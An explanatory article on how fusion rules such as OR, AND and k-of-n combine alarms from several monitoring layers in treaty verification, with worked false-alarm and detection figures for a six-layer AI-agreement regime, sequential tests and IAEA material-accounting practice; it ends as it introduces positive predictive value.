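# Combining Alarms in Treaty Verification: Fusion Rules and Aggregate False Alarm Rates

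## What are a fusion rule and an aggregate false alarm rate?

Treaty verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A regime may use several monitoring methods, such as a seismic network and a satellite that both look for nuclear explosions, and each can raise an alarm without the others. A fusion rule is the procedure that combines these separate reports into one finding. The aggregate false alarm rate is how often that finding is "violation" when nobody has broken the agreement.

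The aggregate false alarm rate depends on the fusion rule as well as on each monitor's own rate. Suppose six monitors watch one site, and each independently gives a false alarm in 5% of checks on a complying party. Under the OR rule, one alarm is enough for a finding of violation. The probability that no monitor alarms is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so the regime wrongly accuses the party in the other 26% of checks. The increase from 5% to 26% comes entirely from the rule. The AND rule requires all six monitors to alarm, so it almost never produces a false accusation, but if each monitor alone detects 60% of violations, the rule detects fewer than 5% of them. The k-of-n rules, which require at least k alarms from n monitors, fall between these two.

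Here, a layer is one monitoring method. A check is one round of monitoring of one site over one period, after which the fusion rule gives one finding. The 26% is a rate per check. An aggregate false alarm rate means little without a unit, because the same regime will have a much higher rate over a hundred sites and ten years than in a single check.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

Each check tests two hypotheses, compliance and violation, so its finding can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a finding of violation against a party that complied. A miss is a finding of compliance when there was a violation, and the detection probability is one minus the probability of a miss. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) explain in *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of their MIT course notes, that the terms come from radar, where a false alarm was a report of an aircraft when none was there. They also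 warn that the two probabilities are conditional on different events. The false alarm probability is the probability of an alarm given compliance, and the detection probability is the probability of an alarm given a violation. If violations are rare, most alarms may therefore be false even when the false alarm probability is only 5%.

Many instruments return a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose a power meter at an AI data centre reports the electricity the site drew beyond what its declared work should need, in units of the meter's typical error (one standard deviation). In this example, readings from a compliant site scatter around 0 in a bell curve, and readings from a violating site scatter around 1.9 with the same spread. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates all the violating readings from all the compliant ones.

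The likelihood ratio measures what a single reading is worth as evidence. It is the probability of the reading under violation divided by its probability under compliance, and for these two curves it works out at exp(1.9r − 1.805) for a reading r. Halfway between the curves, at 0.95, the ratio is 1 and the reading favours neither hypothesis. Five possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
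|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 82% | 1.1 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 60% | 3.7 |
| 1.79 | 3.7% | 54% | 5 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 33% | 14 |
| 3.37 | 0.04% | 7% | 99 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the third column against the second for all possible thresholds. Changing the threshold only moves the meter along its curve, so reducing false alarms always reduces detections too. Reaching a higher curve requires a better meter or more evidence from other sources.

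### The Neyman-Pearson criterion

The usual method in detection theory for choosing the best point on the curve goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They doubted that a test based on probability could, by itself, give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They thought it could instead provide a rule of behaviour under which, in the long run, "we shall not be too often wrong". This approach suits an inspectorate that runs thousands of checks, but is less satisfactory for a government facing one accusation, which will want to know about its own case.

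The Neyman-Pearson criterion is to maximize the detection probability while keeping the false alarm probability within a fixed limit. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best rule under this criterion is to declare a violation whenever the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds a threshold η, set as low as the limit allows.

To prove this, let A be the set of outcomes whose likelihood ratio is at least η, and let B be any other set with the same false alarm probability. Removing the outcomes that A and B share leaves two remainders with equal false alarm probability, δ. Each outcome left in A is at least η times as probable under violation as under compliance, so A's remainder contributes at least ηδ to the detection probability. Each outcome left in B has a ratio below η, so B's remainder contributes at most ηδ. The shared outcomes contribute equally to both sets, so A's detection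 probability is at least as high as B's.

The outcomes in this argument can be patterns of yes-or-no reports from six layers as well as meter readings, so the same lemma governs both raising alarms and fusing them. With yes-or-no reports, however, only certain false alarm probabilities are achievable, and a limit of 1% may fall between two of them. Oppenheim and Verghese note that a randomised rule can reach such a limit exactly, in effect by tossing a weighted coin for borderline patterns. A treaty is unlikely to let a coin toss settle an accusation, so a real regime would stay below its limit and lose a little detection probability.

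The lemma also does not specify what the limit should be. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's old problem of how many judges in a court should have to vote for conviction to convict a prisoner, which is effectively a k-of-n rule. They wrote that the answer depends on the consequences of each error, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine, and that mathematics can only show how to control the risks.

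### Minimising expected cost instead

A different approach puts those consequences into the calculation. Assign a cost to a false alarm and a cost to a miss, estimate how probable a violation was before the check, and choose the rule with the lowest expected cost. Oppenheim and Verghese show that the result is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. If correct findings cost nothing, that threshold is

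η = (probability of compliance × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (probability of violation × cost of a miss).

Suppose one check in a hundred involves a violation and the two errors are equally bad. Then η is 99, the last row of the table, and the meter misses 93% of violations. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, η falls to about 5 and the meter catches 54%. The meter setting therefore depends on the probability of a violation and on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the parties to a treaty would have great trouble agreeing on either.

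Counting all errors equally can be a misleading way to choose a fusion rule when violations are rare. Nardelli, Ramezanipour and colleagues (2015), in *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks With Imperfect Sensing and Communication*, compared voting rules by their total error probability. For rare events and a handful of sensors, they found AND better than a majority vote, with an error probability close to the frequency of the event. A system that never alarmed would have an error probability equal to that frequency, because its only errors would be missed events.

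The Neyman-Pearson criterion is attractive for a treaty mainly because it doesn't require the parties to state a prior probability of violation or how bad each kind of error is. Choosing a false alarm limit still implies a judgement about the errors, however. A 5% limit puts the meter's threshold at a likelihood ratio of 3.7. If one check in a hundred involves a violation, anyone content with that limit is acting as if a miss were about 27 times as bad as a false accusation.

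### The parallel arrangement

The theory of detection with many sensors grew out of radar and military surveillance. From about 1981, engineers extended classical single-detector theory to sensors in different places, and most of the core results date from the following two decades. The theory later found a large civilian use in wireless sensor networks. *Distributed detection and estimation in wireless sensor networks* (Barbarossa, Sardellitti and Di Lorenzo, 2013) describes the problem there as how to build a reliable system out of many potentially unreliable parts.

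Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) review the main designs in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*. In the parallel arrangement, each sensor condenses its own observation into a short report (in the simplest case, yes or no) and sends it to a fusion centre. The sensors do not communicate with one another, and the centre sends nothing back. The centre applies the fusion rule to the reports and announces the finding. In a serial arrangement, each sensor passes its decision to the next and the last one makes the final decision, so a single broken link can do great damage. The parallel arrangement depends on the centre, and if the centre fails or is captured, the whole network is disabled. For a treaty, the centre is whoever is allowed to see all the reports, perhaps an international agency or each government for itself.

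Viswanathan and Varshney state the Neyman-Pearson problem for the whole system. The task is to find the sensors' decision rules and the fusion rule that together minimise the global probability of a miss, while keeping the global false alarm probability, which is the aggregate rate per check, within a set limit. In a simpler version, the sensors' rules are fixed and only the fusion rule is optimised.

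Even the simpler version allows many fusion rules. Six yes-or-no reports can form 64 patterns, and a fusion rule is a list of the patterns that count as a violation, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules. Most are absurd. If the layers are conditionally independent (once we know whether there is a violation, one layer's report gives no further information about another's) and each is at least as likely to alarm under violation as under compliance, then the best rule is monotone, meaning that an additional alarm never changes a finding from violation to compliance. That leaves 168 candidates for four layers, 7,581 for five and about 7.8 million for six. Only six of the candidates for six layers are OR, AND or the k-of-n rules between them.

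### Six layers for agreements on AI

Six is also the number of layers in a proposal for verifying international rules on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider rules on AI development and deployment that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They describe three technical layers and three that depend on people:

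- On-chip security features, functions built into AI chips that keep signed records of what the chips ran.
- Network taps, devices that log a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, which help inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done.
- Whistleblower programmes, which give staff a protected and possibly rewarded way to report violations.
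- Interviews, in which inspectors question staff and look for accounts that do not fit together.
- National intelligence, meaning whatever states learn through human sources, signals interception and cyber operations.

Baker and colleagues call the six mechanisms "largely independent" because a full version of each could verify compliance without the others. This engineering claim does not guarantee conditional independence, which is a claim about probabilities. They assessed the mechanisms partly on their rates of false alarms, but they also write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and nobody can measure the false alarm rate of a device before it is built.

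### The running example

The calculations that follow therefore use invented numbers. They assume six layers, each with a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 60% in any one check. They also assume that the layers are conditionally independent, that each reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", and that all of them report honestly.

In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, each layer must confirm four things: that declared computing happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator has to get past only one of these checks, and a sensible violator will pick the one with the lowest chance of detection. The 60% is therefore best read as a layer's chance of detecting the kind of cheating it is least likely to catch, rather than as an average over all the ways to cheat.

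On these assumptions, an alarm from one layer has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12, and silence has a ratio of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Under conditional independence the ratios multiply, so three silences slightly outweigh one alarm. The OR rule counts one alarm and five silences as a violation, even though their combined ratio is about 0.16, which means the pattern is about six times more probable if the party is complying than if it is cheating.

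## How do OR, AND and k-of-n rules trade false alarms against missed violations?

Each rule declares a violation when at least k of n alarms go off, where k is 1 for OR and n for AND. Raising k makes false accusations rarer and missed violations more common. The binomial distribution, which also describes repeated tosses of a weighted coin, determines the size of this trade-off.

### Deriving the formulas

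If n identical, conditionally independent layers each have false alarm probability p, the aggregate false alarm rate per check under OR is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which generalises the earlier calculation for six layers. The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that no layer raises a false alarm. When p is small, the aggregate rate is a little below n × p. Under AND, the aggregate rate is pⁿ.

For the rules in between, start with the probability of exactly j alarms. Any particular set of j layers alarms while the rest stay silent with probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and there are C(n, j) such sets, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Adding up every count from k to n gives the binomial tail:

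P(at least k alarms) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n.

With six layers that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of exactly three false alarms is 20 × 0.05³ × 0.95³, or 0.21%. Four or more add less than 0.01 percentage points, so the 3-of-6 rule produces an overall false alarm in 0.22% of checks.

Detections follow the same formulas, with the layer's detection probability in place of p. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives the formulas for both false alarms and detections. The OR and AND formulas extend to layers with different probabilities by multiplying the individual probabilities, but the binomial tail holds only if all the layers share the same p.

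A counting rule ignores which layers alarmed. With identical layers this loses nothing, because all patterns with the same number of alarms have the same likelihood ratio, and a threshold on the ratio is then a threshold on the count. Viswanathan and Varshney accordingly give k-of-n as the optimal form of fusion rule for identical sensors. (Unequal layers call for weights.)

Counting alarms also requires little knowledge of the layers. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Detection in a Random Sensor Field* (Niu and Varshney, 2008) considers sensors scattered at random around a target. Background noise determines how often each sensor raises a false alarm, but its detection probability depends on its distance from the target and on the target's power, information the fusion centre lacks. The centre can still choose k to meet a false alarm limit, because the number of false alarms follows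 a binomial distribution that doesn't depend on the target. Similarly, a treaty inspectorate can test its layers for false alarms at sites it knows to be compliant, but it will struggle to measure how well they catch a state that is working hard to hide something.

### Six layers under each rule

For the running example, the formulas give:

| Rule | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Likelihood ratio of the weakest evidence that triggers a finding |
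|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| OR (1-of-6) | 26.5% | 99.6% | 0.16 |
| 2-of-6 | 3.3% | 95.9% | 4.5 |
| 3-of-6 | 0.22% | 82.1% | 129 |
| 4-of-6 | 0.009% | 54.4% | 3,700 |
| 5-of-6 | 0.0002% | 23.3% | 105,000 |
| AND (6-of-6) | 0.000002% | 4.7% | 3 million |

Only the 2-of-6 and 3-of-6 rules produce fewer false alarms and detect more violations than a single layer. OR also detects more violations than a single layer but produces false alarms five times as often, while rules that require four or more alarms detect fewer violations than a single layer.

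Moving from OR to 2-of-6 is a very good trade, since it cuts false alarms by a factor of eight and lowers detection by less than four percentage points. At the other end of the table, moving from 4-of-6 to AND is a very poor one, because it lowers detection by fifty points to remove false alarms that already occurred in fewer than one check in 11,000.

### Adding a seventh layer

If k stays the same, a new layer changes the finding to violation only when it alarms and exactly k − 1 of the other layers have alarmed. The false alarm probability therefore rises by p × P(exactly k − 1 false alarms among the others). Under 3-of-6, exactly two of the six layers raise false alarms in about 3.1% of checks on a complying party, so a seventh layer adds 5% of that, or 0.15 percentage points. When there is a violation, exactly two of the six layers detect it in 13.8% of checks, and the seventh layer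 detects it 60% of the time, so the detection probability rises by 8.3 points.

If k and n both rise by one, the new layer can only block findings. It does so when exactly the old k layers have alarmed and the new layer has not, a case in which the old rule would have made a finding.

| Change | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| OR, from six layers to seven | 26.5% → 30.2% | 99.6% → 99.8% |
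| 3-of-6 to 3-of-7 | 0.22% → 0.38% | 82.1% → 90.4% |
| 3-of-6 to 4-of-7 | 0.22% → 0.02% | 82.1% → 71.0% |
| AND, from six layers to seven | 1 in 64 million → 1 in 1.3 billion | 4.7% → 2.8% |
| 3-of-6 to 4-of-8 | 0.22% → 0.04% | 82.1% → 82.6% |

Adding layers therefore raises the false alarm rate under OR and under any rule with a fixed k, but not under AND. In the last row, adding two layers and requiring one more alarm reduces both false alarms and missed violations. The objection that a seventh monitoring method would produce more false accusations applies only if k stays the same.

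### Adding a weak layer

The seventh layer above was as good as the other six. Under OR, a poor layer can make the whole system much worse, because each of its false alarms becomes a false alarm for the system. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example from identity checks, where a system might combine a voice test with a fingerprint test. The weaker test wrongly accepts 1 impostor in 100 and wrongly rejects 1 genuine person in 100. The stronger test makes each kind of error 1 time in 1,000. Over 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine people, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. An OR rule, which accepts anyone who passes either test, makes 1,099 false accepts and 1 false reject, for a total of 1,100 errors, or 5.5 times as many. An AND rule also makes 1,100 errors, nearly all of them false rejects.

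Under OR the weaker test gets its say only when the stronger one has found no match, and that silence is itself strong evidence. Call the new layer's false alarm probability q and its detection probability w. In terms of the cost threshold η from the previous section, adding the layer to an OR rule lowers the expected cost only if

(w ÷ q) × (likelihood ratio of silence from all the existing layers) > η.

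Daugman weights all errors equally and assumes equal numbers of impostors and genuine people, so η is 1. A pass on the weak test has a likelihood ratio of 99, but a failure on the strong test has a ratio of about 0.001. Their product is about 0.1, well below η, so a pass on the weak test does not outweigh a failure on the strong one.

As a remedy, Daugman also suggests making the weaker test stricter until its false accept rate is below twice the stronger test's error rate. The formulas imply a tighter limit, roughly equal to the stronger test's error rate. A weak test with 150 false accepts per 100,000 would satisfy Daugman's condition, but the pair would make about 250 false accepts, already more than the 200 errors of the strong test alone.

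Suppose the six-layer regime adds a seventh layer that raises false alarms in 20% of checks and detects 30% of violations. Under OR, the aggregate false alarm rate rises from 26.5% to 41.2%, while detection rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%. Under a 3-of-n rule, the false alarm rate rises from 0.22% to 0.83% and detection from 82.1% to 86.2%. This is still a poor trade for anyone mainly worried about false accusations, but it improves detection more than adding the layer under OR does.

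### What happens with many layers

With k fixed, the aggregate false alarm rate rises with n. If every layer keeps its 5% false alarm probability, the 3-of-n rule gives false alarms in 0.22% of checks with six layers and 46% with fifty. Making each layer less sensitive as n grows can hold the aggregate rate constant, but this may not be enough to eliminate errors. Viswanathan and Aalo (1989), in *On counting rules in distributed detection*, proved that for identical sensors, with k or n − k fixed, the error probability tends to zero as n grows only if the probability distributions of the observations meet certain conditions. In one detection example, OR and AND performed worse than a single sensor.

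A small calculation shows how adding layers can reduce detection. Suppose one layer detects 60% of violations at a 5% false alarm rate, and at stricter settings its detection probability never exceeds 12 times its false alarm probability. The regime uses OR and holds its aggregate false alarm rate at 5%. As the number of layers n grows, each layer's false alarm probability must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, and its detection probability shrinks with it, so the expected number of true alarms per violation stops growing. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the regime detects at most 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, of violations, compared with 60% for one layer alone.

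Misses vanish under OR if the ratio of detections to false alarms grows without bound as the setting becomes stricter, which means the ROC curve leaves the origin vertically. Viswanathan and Varshney report that the slope of a sensor's ROC curve at its two ends governs the error rate of large networks. The power meter with bell-curve readings meets the condition for OR because its likelihood ratio keeps growing with the reading, but a layer whose most alarming possible report is only modest evidence does not. For this reason, Viswanathan and Ahsant (2012) advise caution with OR and AND in large networks in *A Review of Sensing and Distributed Detection Algorithms for Cognitive Radio Systems*, a survey about radios that use licensed frequencies when the owners are not transmitting.

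A majority rule behaves differently because its k grows with n. By the law of large numbers, the share of layers that alarm settles near 5% if the party complies and near 60% if it cheats, so with enough layers a threshold of one half separates the two cases almost perfectly. Nardelli and colleagues showed that, as the number of sensors in their wireless networks grows, OR ends up always reporting the event, AND never reports it, and the majority rule's error tends to zero. In one of their examples the event was present about 13% of the time, so the OR rule's total error probability approached 87%. In *New results on large sample performance of counting rules* (2012), Ahsant, Viswanathan and colleagues derived how fast misses disappear when the threshold is a fixed proportion of n.

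Any threshold between 5% and 60% of the layers works as the number of layers grows, not just one half. A majority rule would fail if each layer detected only 40% of violations, because even a cheating party would then usually set off fewer than half the layers. One half isn't a very good choice here either. With 21 layers, requiring 11 alarms gives a false alarm probability of about one in a billion but detects only 83% of violations. Requiring 7 gives a false alarm probability of 0.005% and detects 99.6% of violations. OR with six layers detects the same share but produces about five thousand times as many false alarms.

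A large number of sensors can also make up for the poor quality of each one. In *Distributed Detection and Fusion in a Large Wireless Sensor Network*, Niu and Varshney (2005) found that counting alarms worked very well with weak signals once the network was big enough. Their simulated networks averaged a thousand sensors or more, far more than a treaty with six monitoring methods would have.

### Matching the rule to the costs

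Comparing the likelihood ratios in the six-layer table with the cost threshold η shows which rule has the lowest expected cost. If one check in a hundred involves a violation, the best rule for each balance of costs is:

| Best rule | Balance of costs |
|---|---|
| OR | A miss is 620 to 18,000 times as bad as a false accusation |
| 2-of-6 | A miss is 22 to 620 times as bad |
| 3-of-6 | From a miss 22 times as bad to a false accusation 1.3 times as bad |
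| 4-of-6 | A false accusation is 1.3 to 37 times as bad as a miss |
| 5-of-6 | A false accusation is 37 to 1,060 times as bad |
| AND | A false accusation is 1,060 to 30,000 times as bad |

For values beyond the top of the table, accusing everybody at every check would lead to lower losses, and for values beyond the bottom, never accusing anybody would. The monitoring would not affect the outcome in either case.

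OR therefore suits a treaty under which one missed violation would be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm, perhaps because it leads only to a request for an explanation. If violations occur in one check in a thousand instead, a miss must be about 6,300 times as bad as a false alarm for OR to be the right choice. AND suits a treaty that a single false accusation would end and under which a missed violation does limited harm. That combination is odd, because a treaty whose violations hardly matter is not worth much protection. A government that fears a false accusation will usually do better with 4-of-6, which still catches more than half of violations.

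The case for OR is much stronger if the layers watch for different things. Viswanathan and Varshney note that where the coverage areas of sensors do not fully overlap, some sensors may receive a signal that others miss. Suppose only national intelligence could detect a particular hidden data centre, with its usual 60% chance, and the other five layers could raise only false alarms. OR would then raise an alarm in 69% of checks. The 2-of-6 rule would do so in only 14%, because it would nearly always need a false alarm from another layer to coincide with the true one.

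## How many false alarms would a regime raise across many sites and years?

Suppose an agreement on AI covers 200 data centres, and inspectors check each one every month for ten years. That makes 200 × 12 × 10 = 24,000 checks. If every site complies throughout, and each check wrongly finds a violation with probability p, the expected number of false alarms is λ = 24,000 × p.

This multiplication is valid even if the checks are not independent, because expected values always add. The chance of at least one false alarm does require independence, and is then 1 − (1 − p)²⁴⁰⁰⁰. When there are many checks and p is small, the Poisson distribution gives a simpler approximation that depends only on λ. The probability of exactly r false alarms is e^(−λ) λʳ ÷ r!, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). For the running example:

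| Rule | Expected false alarms in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 6,360 | Practically certain |
| 2-of-6 | 790 | Practically certain |
| 3-of-6 | 54 | Practically certain |
| 4-of-6 | 2 | 87% |
| 5-of-6 | 0.04 | 4% |
| AND | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

Under the OR rule, the regime would accuse about 53 of the 200 complying sites every month. The 3-of-6 rule has a false alarm probability of only 0.22% per check but would produce a false accusation about every ten weeks. Under the 4-of-6 rule, there is a 13% chance of no false alarms in the decade and a 16% chance of four or more.

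These totals depend heavily on the assumed 5% false alarm rate for each layer. Under a k-of-n rule, the aggregate rate is roughly proportional to the layer's rate raised to the power k. If each layer gave false alarms in 10% of checks, a 3-of-6 rule would produce about 380 false alarms in ten years instead of 54, and a 4-of-6 rule about 30 instead of 2.

False alarms in different months are probably not independent either. A power meter that reads too high in January will probably still do so in February, so false alarms would come in runs at the same site. For a given λ, this lowers the chance that the regime ever makes a false accusation, but a party that is falsely accused once is likely to be accused several times.

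### A limit for the whole decade

To expect only one false alarm in ten years, the regime needs a false alarm probability of 1/24,000 per check, or about 0.004%. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 63%. The 4-of-6 rule produces about twice as many false alarms as this limit allows. The 5-of-6 rule stays far below the limit but has only a 23% chance of detecting a violation in each check. Reducing each layer's false alarm probability from 5% to about 4.1% would bring 4-of-6 within the limit. If every layer had the power meter's ROC curve, this reduction would lower the rule's detection probability from 54% to 47%.

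A stricter aim is to limit the probability of even one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted probability by the number of checks. It works whether or not the checks are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the family-wise error rate to 5% over the decade's 24,000 checks, each check may have a false alarm probability of at most 0.05/24,000, or 1 in 480,000.

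If the power meter were the only instrument, its threshold would have to rise from 1.64 to about 4.6 standard deviations to meet the limit, and its detection probability would fall from 60% to 0.3%. With six layers the loss is smaller. A 5-of-6 rule meets the limit with a detection probability of 23%, compared with 82% for 3-of-6. *False Discovery Rate Based Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantines* (2012), a paper on networks in which some sensors report falsely, also describes a significant loss of detection probability under the Bonferroni correction.

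The detection rate depends on which checks share the 5% limit. If the limit applies to each monthly round of 200 checks, the limit per check is 0.025%, and the 4-of-6 rule is strict enough to meet it. The regime then detects 54% of violations per check, but it accepts a false alarm risk of up to 5% in each of 120 months.

### Limiting the share of false findings

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, meaning the expected proportion of false findings among all findings of violation. Their procedure uses p-values. A site's p-value is the probability of evidence at least as strong as that observed there if the site is complying. For one round of m sites and a limit γ on the false discovery rate, the inspectorate would:

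1. Rank the sites from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Find the last site in the ranking whose p-value is no greater than its rank times γ/m.
3. Declare a violation at that site and at every site ranked before it.

With 200 sites and γ at 5%, the limit is 0.025% for the first site in the ranking, 0.05% for the second, and so on. A site with four alarms has a p-value of 0.009% and always qualifies. A site with three alarms has a p-value of 0.22%, so it qualifies only if at least nine sites have three or more alarms that month. The procedure is therefore equivalent to a 3-of-6 rule in those months and a 4-of-6 rule in all others. Months of the first kind would become likely only if about eleven of the 200 sites were cheating at once.

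Sensor networks often face a similar problem, because each sensor may or may not have a target nearby. *Distributed Detection in Sensor Networks with Limited Range Multi-Modal Sensors* (2008) argues for using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in this setting. It reports that separate Neyman-Pearson tests at each location and the Bonferroni correction, which both use thresholds that do not depend on the data, generally perform poorly on false alarms and misses. The fusion centre must rank p-values to apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but many sensors send only a yes or a no. The 2012 paper on falsely reporting sensors describes a distributed version of the procedure that performs as well as the central one.

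Limiting the false discovery rate would add little to a treaty with rare violations. If all parties comply, every finding is false, so limiting that rate amounts to limiting the chance of any false finding in the round. A finding at one site would also depend on results at others. Three alarms at one data centre would lead to a finding only if at least eight other sites looked suspicious that month, and the accused government could reasonably object that other states' conduct has no bearing on its own.

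### Adding up evidence over months

Under all the rules so far, inspectors discard each month's evidence once they make a finding. This is wasteful if violations last for months, as they would under the rules Baker and colleagues consider, because inspectors would then usually have several chances to catch each violation.

A sequential test carries evidence forward. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), or Page's test, keeps a running total S and updates it after each observation y:

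S(new) = max(0, S(old) + y − k).

The constant k pulls the total back towards zero while nothing is wrong, and the test gives an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. In the running example, y can be the number of layers that alarm in a month. With k = 2 and h = 3, a month with five alarms triggers a finding at once, and so do three consecutive months with three alarms each.

The next table compares this test with rules applied to each month separately. It assumes that the running total is zero when the violation begins and that the layers' misses are independent from month to month.

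| Rule | Expected false alarms in ten years | Detected within one month | Within two months | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 54 | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| 4-of-6 | 2 | 54% | 79% | 91% |
| 5-of-6 | 0.04 | 23% | 41% | 55% |
| CUSUM | 0.05 | 23% | 68% | 89% |

By the third month CUSUM detects nearly as many violations as 4-of-6, with about one-fortieth of the false alarms. But it is slower, and will usually miss a violation that ends within a month. The later columns overstate detection for every rule, because a cheat who can evade the network taps in March can probably still evade them in April.

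A sequential test has no fixed end, so engineers judge it by its average run length, the average time until it gives an alarm. The alarm rate is the inverse of the average run length (*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, 2020). For the test in the table, the average run length at a complying site is about 455,000 months. A regime monitoring 200 such sites would therefore raise one false alarm about every 190 years.

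CUSUM can also combine different kinds of data before making a decision. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) tested this only on simulated nuclear shipments, looking for diversions in two types of data. At every false alarm rate tested, a CUSUM that analysed both types jointly detected diversions with a much shorter average delay than methods that analysed each type separately.

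### What nuclear inspectors accept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has faced the problem of repeated tests for decades. At plants that handle material in bulk, such as liquids and powders, its inspectors evaluate a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

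Because of measurement error, the result is rarely zero even when nothing is missing, so the evaluators test whether it is too large for such error to explain.

In the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA wrote that it usually set the false alarm probability for such tests at 5% or less. In the 2022 edition, it describes the value as generally small and gives 1% as an example. It also mentions limits of two or three standard deviations on either side of zero, which correspond to false alarm probabilities of about 4.6% and 0.3%. In both editions, the IAEA explains that the probability is set low to minimise the discrepancies and false anomalies that inspectors must investigate.

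Other researchers still use a 5% false alarm rate. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) targets 5%, with a 10% chance of a miss. Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, describe 5% per year as the convention for material accounting. If 200 plants each closed one balance a year for ten years, a 5% limit would give 100 false alarms and a 1% limit would give 20. The same limits applied to each of the 24,000 monthly checks would give 1,200 and 240.

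Stricter limits on false alarms would make losses at a large plant harder to detect. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Its yearly balance has a standard deviation of 24 kg, or 0.3% of throughput. At a 5% false alarm probability, the plant would have to lose 3.3 standard deviations, or about 79 kg, before the test had a 95% chance of detecting the loss. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb. The chance of detecting the 79 kg loss falls to about 83% with a 1% false alarm probability, and to about 62% with a threshold of three standard deviations.

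#### How repeated balances accumulate error

The IAEA also examines trends and the cumulative material unaccounted for, which is the sum of successive balances. The intermediate inventories cancel in that sum because each period's closing inventory is the next period's opening inventory, but the errors in receipts and shipments remain. Random errors partly offset one another, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of balances. A systematic error, such as a scale that always reads slightly high, grows in direct proportion to that number.

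Suppose each month's transfers add a random error of 1 kg and a constant systematic error of 0.5 kg, both expressed as standard deviations. After twelve months the random part has grown to about 3.5 kg and the systematic part to 6 kg, giving a combined standard deviation of 6.9 kg. An evaluator who allowed only for random error might set a limit of three standard deviations, or 10.4 kg, and expect a false alarm of loss in 0.13% of years. The true rate would be 6.7%, about fifty times higher. Inspectors could make the same mistake with power meters at data centres if they added up readings without allowing for calibration errors.

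#### When to test

Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Compliance Quantified*, use game theory as well as statistics to model compliance with international agreements. Game theory is relevant because the inspected party can choose when to cheat. In an example from Burr and colleagues, a yearly test with a 5% false alarm probability has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3 standard deviations that falls within one year. If the diverter instead takes half the material late in one year and half early in the next, each year's balance has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, and the overall detection probability drops to 75%.

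Page's test has no yearly boundary to exploit. Burr and colleagues set it to average about 20 years between false alarms, which matches 5% a year, and simulated the same losses:

| Loss, in standard deviations of the yearly balance | Yearly test | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, spread across two years | 75% | 79% |
| 3.3, in a single balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65, in a single balance period | 50% | 96% |

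The gain for the slow loss is small because a yearly balance already adds up twelve months of evidence. Burr and colleagues point out that closing balances less often can improve the detection of slow losses. *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* similarly finds that the inspector's best test uses the cumulative total if the time of detection is unimportant and the operator must fix the diversion plan in advance.

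Detection time matters when the missing material could become a weapon within weeks. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, therefore compared sequential tests, including Page's, by expected time to detection as well as by the chance of catching an abrupt loss. Inspectors can also run several tests together if the tests share one false alarm limit. Burr and colleagues combined a test within each period with another across periods. They had to use simulation to divide the yearly 5% limit between the two tests because the plant's data streams were correlated.

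#### From a statistical alarm to a conclusion

Under its 2022 glossary, the IAEA classifies a significant difference from a material balance as a possible anomaly, which might result from diversion but might also have an innocent cause. The difference alone isn't a finding that the state has diverted material, so inspectors seek an explanation. The agency reports to the state on each inspection, usually within 60 days, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. It reports the material unaccounted for over the balance period in a separate statement.

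If the state's explanations and routine inspections do not provide enough information, the IAEA may conduct a special inspection after consulting the state. If a discrepancy remains unresolved, the agency may determine that declared material is missing. To reach its annual conclusion on each state, it considers inspection results, the state's declarations, satellite images and other information, and internal committees review the findings.

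## How likely is it that an alarm means a violation?

An agency deciding what to conclude from an alarm needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that come from real violations. This value depends on the false alarm probability, the detection probability and how common violations are.

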